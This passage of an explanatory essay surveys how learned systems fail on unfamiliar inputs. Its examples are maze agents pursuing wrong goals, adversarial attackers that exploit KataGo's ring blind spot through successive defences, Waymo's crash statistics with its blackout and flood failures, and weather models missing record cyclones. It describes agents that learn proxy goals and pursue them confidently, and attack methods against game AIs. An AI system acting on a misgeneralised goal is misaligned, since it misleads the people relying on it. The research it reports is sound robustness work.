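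OpenAI's algorithm had the same limitation, because it could automatically widen ranges only for settings that people had listed. Its random disturbances added some variation beyond those settings, because they did not represent any particular physical effect. But they would not have helped if, for example, every simulated cube had to end up in the same place in the hand and the policy had learned to move it there instead of following instructions.

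It is also hard to know beforehand how much variation is enough. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agents did better as this region grew, but they still relied partly on the location until the region was quite large. In the coin game, a small amount of variation had already produced much of the improvement.

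Features other than location can also coincide in training. One agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The training examples did not distinguish colour from shape, so neither choice is wrong until the developer specifies which mattered. Another agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

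In that last example, only the ratio of keys to chests had changed in the new mazes. A developer could easily have carefully varied the size of the maze and the positions of the keys and chests but kept that ratio fixed. Once someone notices such an ambiguity, the agent's failure is easy to foresee, and the missing variation is often simple to add. The agent gives no warning, because it moves towards the wrong goal as purposefully as it did towards the right one.

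### A Go program that loses to weak players

Two-player games seem to offer a way around this problem, because a program can practise against a copy of itself, and training rewards each copy for exploiting the other's weaknesses. KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, learned this way. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, but only with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the match, he had called it "currently impossible" to beat such a program on even terms, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

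Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program that beat KataGo on even terms in nearly every game. The attacker trained only on games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It could give KataGo's network any position and see the response, but it could not see the network's parameters.

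A game of Go ends when both players pass. Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

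Training a new attacker against the corrected program revealed a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, usually around some of the attacker's own, and then captured the ring. KataGo could have saved the ring but did not detect the threat in time. For most of the game, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often lowered this estimate only one move before losing the ring.

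A "visit" is one exploration of a continuation by KataGo before it chooses a move, so more visits mean more search. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. More search helped, but not enough to be a practical defence.

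The attacker was not a good Go player. It lost to human amateurs whom KataGo would have beaten easily, because they did not make KataGo's mistake. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from records of the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone.

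Other Go programs shared the weakness. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and human players have used the trick against several more. Different groups had trained these programs separately, but the programs' failures were correlated. The programs had similar designs and had all learned by playing themselves, so replacing one with another would have offered little protection.

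### Defences that worked until the next attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 with a form of simulated variation, starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This stopped the original attacker. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a May 2023 version of KataGo beat that attacker in 94.1% of games even without search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

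Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes the board by building up from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might evaluate groups by a local rule that fails for large rings. A vision transformer does not have this built-in bias towards neighbouring points.

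Newly trained attackers overcame all three defences. The table shows how often they won, with Wang and colleagues' results for comparison.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
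| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every version of KataGo in these rows had a weakness that somebody could find with moderate effort. The attacker in the nine-round experiment, for example, needed about a quarter of the computing power that had gone into the program it attacked. The rows do not show that KataGo became easier to beat between 2023 and 2024, because the attackers differed and had different amounts of training.

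Most of the successful attacks still used rings, but the new rings differed from the old ones in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. To human players, these differences are minor and make the attack no harder to stop. KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular kinds of ring rather than rings in general. One new attack of a different kind got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recovering. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

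The nine rounds brought some protection. The final program beat all eight earlier attackers in the series. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker, using less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program. It won 81% of games when the program searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The repeated defence had made attacks trained with little computing power unreliable against a program that searched more, but an attacker with more training could still win.

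In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the newer attacks to its training. The May 2024 version in the table resulted from this training, and Tseng and colleagues beat it with a larger ring. Shin's victory in 2026 does not show whether the weakness remains. The Korea Times reported that he played calmly for territory in the deciding game, so that game tested KataGo's ordinary strength.

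### Chance disturbances and searching opponents

A few well-chosen examples can change a learned system's behaviour, as they did in the coin game and KataGo. Moving the coin in 2% of levels taught agents to look for it elsewhere, and including ring positions in 0.08% of practice games made KataGo almost immune to the original attacker. The agents could also find coins in places where no coin had been during training, but KataGo remained vulnerable to rings that looked slightly different from those in its practice games.

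Part of the explanation may be that the researchers placed the test coins at random. Nobody trained an opponent to search for levels in which a corrected agent would still miss the coin, and such an opponent might well find some. The robot hand also faced disturbances that the researchers had thought of, rather than ones selected from thousands because they made it drop the cube.

A program's expected error depends on how often each situation arises. Suppose a Go program plays perfectly except in one kind of position, which arises in one of every 100,000 games against ordinary opponents. Because of this weakness, it loses about one game in 100,000. But an opponent who knows how to bring the position about can do so in nearly every game, and so win nearly every game. Widening the range of training situations usually makes such weaknesses rarer, which is very valuable when disturbances come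 by chance, but an opponent needs only one remaining weakness to beat the program.

In a nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues found that developing new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to defend against them. They therefore suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, if researchers could find attacks using less computing power. Wang and colleagues also thought it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing power to be practical. So far, however, each defence has failed against new attackers, even though Go should be an easy case because its rules are exact, a player can make only a limited number of moves, and the program is already far better than any person.

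Attackers may also exploit the defences. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents attacked and defended driving software in a simulator over eight rounds. On a 60-metre route without other traffic, the simulated car reached its goal in 18 of 40 matches, ran out of time in 16 and collided with something in 6. The study, which also covers a walking robot, reports that attackers turned to attacking the newest defence in the fifth and sixth rounds. The evidence is weak because there was only one run for each machine, but it fits the results from Go.

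People also lose to unexpected moves, but they can change their approach after a single defeat. Shin began the first game of his match with an estimated 99% chance of winning, but lost after struggling with an unfamiliar move and later miscalculating, according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Two days later he won after choosing a long, well-known opening sequence that settled about a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room for surprises. The KataGo networks that researchers attacked did not change between games, so the same trick kept working until somebody retrained them. Tseng and colleagues propose, as one possible defence, updating the program while attackers are still learning to exploit it.

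## Robotaxis and human drivers: the average record, a blackout and a flooded road

Researchers found KataGo's weakness by training an attacker to search for it. Few road users are trying to defeat a driverless taxi, so it mostly meets unfamiliar situations by chance and can drive for a long time without meeting one. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has published enough mileage data for researchers to compare its cars with human drivers. Its average record is very good, but a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 and a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026 exposed weaknesses that the average did not show.

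A Waymo car combines learned components with written rules, and it can send a question to a person at a remote centre. It therefore uses all three kinds of system in our comparison, and a different part went wrong in each of the two incidents.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's published safety data, they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury. That is about 3 serious crashes instead of an expected 58, and about 183 injury crashes instead of an expected 1,024. The 95% figure is imprecise because it is based on so few crashes. The usual 95% confidence limits for a count of three put the reduction between about 85% and 99%.

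The 58 and the 1,024 are estimates based on a benchmark that Waymo's own researchers built from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. The researchers included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They also counted each vehicle in a crash rather than each crash. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. The per-driver rate is the fair one to compare with a robotaxi's.

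Waymo's researchers then adjust the benchmark in two ways. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the researchers in effect divide the reported injury rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For example, if people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and a robotaxi fleet does three quarters of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.

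The table shows the resulting injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate varies fairly little from city to city, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. Whether a city's result is nearer 65% or 90% therefore depends mostly on the benchmark, which is the less certain of the two figures. Kristofer Kusano, a Waymo researcher, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, 2026) that the company knows exactly when and where its cars drove, and that such information is much harder to get for human drivers.

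Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust the comparison for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages, and that its cities get little snow. The benchmark also reflects how people actually drive, including when they are drunk, tired or distracted, so a robotaxi that beats it may not beat a sober driver who is watching the road.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It handled unreported crashes the opposite way from Waymo, leaving the human figures alone and removing minor crashes from the robotaxi figures. The researchers read 736 crash reports that companies with automated vehicles had filed between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about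 only 22% of the crashes.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own result.

The agreement is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses, but it isn't fully independent confirmation because the mileage still came from Waymo. The study is also a preprint and ends before Waymo drove most of its 271 million miles. Estimates for human drivers also differ a lot. Teoh and colleagues give 1.27 injury crashes per million miles around San Francisco, about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. They included the whole urban region, including Oakland, and didn't adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had a lower injury-crash rate than either estimate, so the choice between them affects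 only the size of Waymo's advantage.

Empty cars account for some of the difference in injuries. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo was empty, so fewer people could get hurt. But Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, and airbags do not depend on passengers in the same way, so I doubt empty cars explain more than a small part of the result.

Waymo's software mostly prevents the crashes that its own driving would cause. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The second difference could be due to chance, since there were only 13 such crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the cars are safer than people "on a limited scale".

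### What an average leaves out

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. In the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), experts similarly said that the data reflect limited operating conditions. Comparing the cars with human drivers on the same streets is fair, but it doesn't show how either would drive elsewhere or in unfamiliar situations.

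Even on those streets, an average barely reflects rare conditions, because each condition counts only in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a condition makes up one mile in 100,000, and a Waymo is 1,000 times as likely as usual to injure somebody in it. The average would rise from 0.67 to about 0.677 injury crashes per million miles (0.67 + 0.00001 × 670), a 1% increase that would be too small to notice in the table above.

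A crash rate also leaves out harm that involves no crash. If a car blocks a junction for ten minutes while an ambulance waits behind it, that time counts as safe driving because the car hit nothing.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, the software first sends a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for the reply.

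In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) described how this arrangement broke down. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above usual and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and tried to park its cars or return them to the depot.

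Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in up to 64, someone had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most were reported between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked seven public transport vehicles. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half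 hours on the line, mostly on hold. The city warns that its records were never meant to measure the effect of robotaxis, and that this effect is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

The cars generally recognised the dark signals and had a sensible rule for crossing them. The problem was that another rule made them wait for a person, and too few people were available. Delays grow quickly once requests exceed what the assistants can handle. As a rough example, if they can answer 20 requests a minute and receive 19, nearly every car gets a prompt reply. If they receive 25, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last in line will wait 15 minutes.

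This result counts against the hope that learned systems will be safe if they can recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. A pharmacist who phones the doctor about a strange prescription delays one patient, but if every pharmacist in the city phones the same doctor on the same afternoon, the doctor can't answer them all. Waymo's cars usually ask for confirmation for unrelated reasons, so their requests are spread out, but the blackout gave hundreds of them the same reason within a few hours. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmations early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

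Some people had foreseen this in outline. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, recalls that he and a colleague had called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants, and that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for emergencies. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when San Francisco's dispatchers had to call Waymo's hotline five times during another emergency without getting an effective response. But nobody outside the company could have worked out how many cars it would take for the queue to start growing.

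Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam requires moving particular cars first, which is hard if the software and the assistants treat every car as a separate case. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the worse possibility of hundreds of cars getting stuck during an earthquake, flood or fire. Mobile networks also went down in parts of San Francisco that weekend, and a car without a connection can't get a reply however many assistants are on duty.

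Human drivers are also supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they did not do so smoothly. Police officers had to direct traffic at some junctions, and Waymo's filing mentions erratic driving by others. Neither the company nor the city gives a crash rate for people at dark signals that day, so we can't say whether the robotaxis crossed more safely. A hesitant person watches the other drivers, edges forward and goes. They may misjudge the gap, but unlike a hesitant robotaxi, they don't need permission from an office that is dealing with several hundred other cars.

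Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in such requests. It has also added a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that its cars there send fewer requests. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and agreed that first responders had had to do too much of the work of removing stalled cars.

### Water on a fast road in San Antonio

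On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. It slowed, drove in, and the water carried it away. Nobody was hurt. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, according to Fox Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, a car on a higher-speed road may slow but not stop after it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The defect is in the car's response to the water, which it detects at least in part. This may be because stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, but that is a guess.

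The cars were too ready to stop and wait in the blackout, while the car in the flood was too ready to carry on, so a developer can't correct both errors by making the software generally more or less cautious. According to witnesses cited in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*, a Waymo in Austin blocked a lane in early May, a few weeks after the flood, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. The car may have been following the new restrictions, or it may have behaved this way before them. Either way, the difficulty is judging the water's depth, and a threshold that keeps cars out of every flood will also stop them at some large puddles.

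People also drive onto flooded roads, as the robotaxi did in San Antonio, often enough that the US National Weather Service has a slogan against it, "Turn Around, Don't Drown". Drivers who know a road may underestimate the water on it, and they also want to get where they're going. I know of no figures comparing how often people and robotaxis drive into the floods they encounter, so we can't tell from this case whether the car did worse than a person would have. But the case shows that a car with an excellent average record could have a basic gap in its behaviour that went unnoticed until it met a flood on a fast road.

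### One driver in thousands of cars

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of the flood, and regulators estimated that 100% of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Every car has essentially the same driving system, so they all share its faults, just as Ariane's backup computer had the same fault as the main one.

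If 1,000 human drivers each have an independent 2% chance of driving into a particular kind of flood, about 20 of them will do it, and it's very unlikely that 100 will. If 1,000 identical robotaxis run software that has a 2% chance of handling this kind of flood wrongly, the expected number is also 20, but either none of them or all 1,000 will drive in. The average over many such risks may be the same for both groups, but a city's emergency services would much rather deal with 20 cars in the water every time than with 1,000 cars once.

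Shared software also makes repairs much faster. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps on the day of the flood, and NHTSA (2026) confirms that every affected car had this interim update by 20 April. When a person drives into a flood, that driver learns from it, but other drivers in the city learn little or nothing. The permanent remedy was still in development when NHTSA wrote, so Waymo had so far dealt with flooded roads mainly by keeping its cars away from them.

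Fast repair can make up for shared faults when failures come one at a time, but it gives little protection against a situation that reaches the whole fleet at once. Floods usually catch one car before the others, so a company that reacts within hours can limit 1,000 possible failures to one or two. The blackout affected hundreds of cars within the same few hours. Waymo suspended its service less than an hour after the requests began to pile up, but by then the cars were already in the road.

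A repair can also fail everywhere at once. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that had let its cars pass stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the date on which Waymo said all its cars had it. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because the period after the fix was long, the fleet was growing, and people had started looking for such incidents. Still, it means regulators can't assume that a fast repair is a good one.

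New faults keep appearing as the cars' territory grows. In July 2026, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) because its cars might drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. According to the report, the software may fail to recognise the zone or may give too much priority to avoiding another hazard. The benchmark comparison excludes freeways, so the 82% and 95% figures do not apply to them.

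### Testing in a simulator

Developers test driving software in simulators before they release it, because they can't wait for a real flood to find out what their cars will do in one. The robot hand learned through varied practice in simulation, but here the software stays fixed while developers look for its mistakes.

The simplest method is to replay a real drive by feeding the recorded sensor data to a new version of the software and checking what it would have done. This is very realistic until the new version acts differently from the old one. If it brakes earlier, the recorded car behind won't react and may drive straight through it. The simulator therefore needs a model of how other road users react, and from then on the result is only as realistic as that model.

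Developers can also alter the recording. They might have a pedestrian step out half a second sooner, make the road wet or speed up an oncoming car, and so turn one near miss into hundreds of variants. These variants stay close to events that have happened. Developers can also use a learned model, called a world model, to generate scenes that no car has recorded, including what the cameras and other sensors would pick up. Waymo announced its own world model in 2026. A tester can use one to put a car in front of a flood on demand. But a flood unlike anything in the world model's training data is out-of-distribution for the simulator as well as for the car. The water may look right in the picture while the depth, the reflections or the pull of the current are wrong.

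As evidence that simulated results match the road, Waymo cites a study in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

The perfect score is less impressive than it seems, because software that does not speed or run red lights will avoid crashes that people caused by doing those things. The 82% is harder to achieve, and it depends on the reconstruction being accurate to fractions of a second. Still, the same pattern later appeared on the road, where Waymo's cars had a bigger advantage over human drivers in avoiding rear-ending other vehicles than in avoiding being rear-ended. I take this as modest support for the simulator, because the two sets of crashes differ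 too much in severity to compare the numbers, and both consist of familiar kinds of crash.

A stronger test would be to record the simulator's predictions for each kind of crash before a release and compare them with what happens afterwards. Waymo says it uses its road data in roughly this way, to check the methods it uses to approve new software. This can work for rear-end collisions, which are common enough to count, but there may be only one real case of a flood on a fast road. Engineers can at least rerun that case in the simulator, as the Ariane investigators did, and see whether the simulated car slows and drives into the water as the real one did. If it does, they have some reason to trust the simulator on slightly deeper or shallower water.

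Even with better graphics, a simulation can only reveal a failure if somebody has decided to include the parts that cause it. A simulation of one Waymo at one dark signal would have shown the car doing well, since real cars crossed 7,000 of them. The failure only appears when the simulation contains hundreds of cars, the remote assistants, the queue between them and the traffic that builds up behind a stationary car. Deciding to include a part is hardest when it has never caused serious trouble.

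### How many miles would be enough?

The alternative to simulation is to drive until the record speaks for itself. The calculation that gave 3 billion failure-free flights for aircraft software works for miles too. When one would expect three events, the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−3), or about 5%. After *n* miles with no serious events, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate per mile is at most about:

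upper limit = 3 / *n*

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

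Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026, with 271.3 million miles, but its cars had been involved in fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times describes two in that period, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona, and says that the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either. The benchmark comparison ignores fault, so both count. With two fatal crashes instead of none, the upper limit rises from 3 / *n* to about 6.3 / *n*, which gives 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million.

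The best estimate for Waymo, 0.7 per 100 million miles, is a third of the human rate, but the upper limit is just above the human rate. This fits Waymo's statement that it has not driven enough to test its effect on deaths. The calculation is also generous in treating all the miles as driven by one unchanging driver. Waymo has replaced the software many times since 2020, and it pools the versions because the record of any single one would be too short.

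For rare conditions, the same rule gives only a weak limit. If none of the 7,000 crossings at dark signals ended in a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate would be 3 / 7,000, or about one in 2,300 crossings, which would be a terrible rate for any driver. The rule also requires the crossings to be independent, but these took place on one day in one city with much the same software, so they provide less evidence than 7,000 separate tests would.

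### The chance of meeting something new

The 3/*n* rule needs a named event to count. A developer would also like to know how often the cars will meet a kind of event that is not on any list. There is a way to estimate this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / total number of events

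Suppose a company has logged 10,000 unusual events and sorted them into types, and 300 of the types have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a type the company has never seen is 300 / 10,000, or 3%.

We can use the log to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a type not yet seen. Suppose we take one of the 10,000 events out of the log at random and treat it as the next event. Its type would be new only if it appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of the 300 events whose type occurred once. Those are 3% of the log, and the next event should be much like the logged ones, so the chance that its type is new should be about 3%.

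More driving lowers the chance that the next unusual event is of a new type, but a company that expands its fleet quickly can still meet new types more often. If the log grows to 100,000 events and 1,000 types have occurred once, the chance falls from 3% to 1%. But if the larger fleet meets ten times as many unusual events a day, it meets new types more than three times as often as before.

The estimate is valid only if future events come from the same mixture as past ones, so it doesn't apply to a new city or to the first winter with snow. It doesn't measure how the car will cope with a new event, or how bad the result could be. It also depends on how finely someone divides the log into types. The San Antonio flood was familiar if "water on the road" is one type, but new if "impassable water on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit" is its own type. The blackout is even harder to classify,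 because each car in it met a dark signal, a type Waymo knew well. The number of cars that requested help at the same time was new, and a log that records one car's events at a time has no entry for that.

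## Forecasting record-breaking weather: learned models, physics-based models and human forecasters

Weather forecasters have far more unprecedented events to study than Waymo, which had a single flood on a fast road to learn from. Every place has its own weather record for each month, and thousands of these records are broken every year. Researchers can therefore compare how learned and physics-based models forecast the same records. Their studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict each other, but much of the disagreement is about what counts as a good forecast of a record.

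### Two ways to make a forecast

Both kinds of model start from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current temperature, wind, pressure and humidity on a grid around the globe. Weather services make the analysis by correcting a recent forecast with new measurements.

A physics-based model is an engineered system that uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how each value on the grid will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the time of the forecast. People write and tune formulas to approximate processes too small for the grid to represent, such as single clouds. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading model of this kind.

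A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. It is trained on pairs of atmospheric states, often six hours apart, from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Training adjusts the network until it can predict the later state closely from the earlier one. A network that predicts six hours ahead makes a five-day forecast by running 20 times, with each output used as the next input.

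Suppose the highest July temperature ever measured in some town is 40°C, and the coming week will bring 41°C. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that the equations of a physics-based model do not change at a historical record. Air at 41°C obeys the same laws as air at 39°C. The model's tuned formulas may get less accurate in extreme conditions, but not because the town's record has been passed. A learned model has no example of 41°C in that town in July, so its training data do not determine what it will forecast, and it may have learned something like the capped rule for the ten-litre bucket.

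Weather that breaks a local record can still be common elsewhere. In July 2022 the temperature in the United Kingdom reached 40°C for the first time, but the training data for a global model included many examples of such heat from hotter countries. Experiments are needed to determine whether those examples help the model forecast temperatures in London.

### Training without the strongest storms

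The most direct experiment is to remove a kind of event from the training data and see whether the model can still forecast it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with tropical cyclones, which are called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. They trained the weather model FourCastNet from scratch on five different selections of ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015.

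One selection contained all the data. The researchers made another by removing every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which took out a quarter of the data and nearly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of the five strength classes. For a control selection, they removed the same amount of data at random but left in all the strong cyclones, so that a smaller training set could not explain the results. One of the remaining two selections excluded strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, and the other only in the North Atlantic. The researchers trained 25 networks in all, five on each selection with different random seeds.

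They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, starting each forecast from 51 slightly different estimates of the initial weather. Networks trained on the full data or the control selection forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Networks trained on data without strong cyclones in any part of the world failed to forecast the strengthening.

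Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023, is a typical case. In nearly all forecasts from the full and control networks, Lee's pressure eventually fell below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. In every forecast from the deprived networks, Lee weakened at first and then strengthened very slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980. These networks predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in their output indicated an error.

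The deprived networks did no better when the forecast began with a storm stronger than any in their training data. They forecast that it would weaken towards the range they had been trained on, much as other networks drift towards a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs. Across all 20 storms, none of their forecasts reached the lowest pressure that occurred. A few fell to 970 hectopascals, but only because the simulated atmosphere had become unstable.

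The usual tests would not have revealed this weakness, because the networks trained without the stronger cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms. But somebody who knew which storms were missing from the training data could have guessed that the forecasts would be too weak.

Networks trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean still had some skill at forecasting them there. They forecast strengthening for all the storms tested in that ocean, and pressures well below 970 hectopascals for many of them. In the western Pacific, they did about as well as the fully trained networks on 3 of 13 storms. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly encode location on the globe, so the network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

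Even the networks deprived of examples from every region had low pressure in their training data, because the data still included strong storms from outside the tropics, which also have it. These storms didn't help. They draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas a tropical cyclone draws it from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. Examples from elsewhere seem to help only if they involve the same physical process.

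In a tropical cyclone, the inward pull of the low pressure nearly balances two outward effects, the centrifugal force and the Coriolis force from the Earth's rotation. The cyclones in ERA5 show this balance, but the networks' forecasts did not show it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The fully trained networks were no better at this than the deprived ones, yet they still forecast Category 5 storms. This suggests that the deprived networks failed mainly for lack of examples rather than lack of physics.

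### A quarter of a million records

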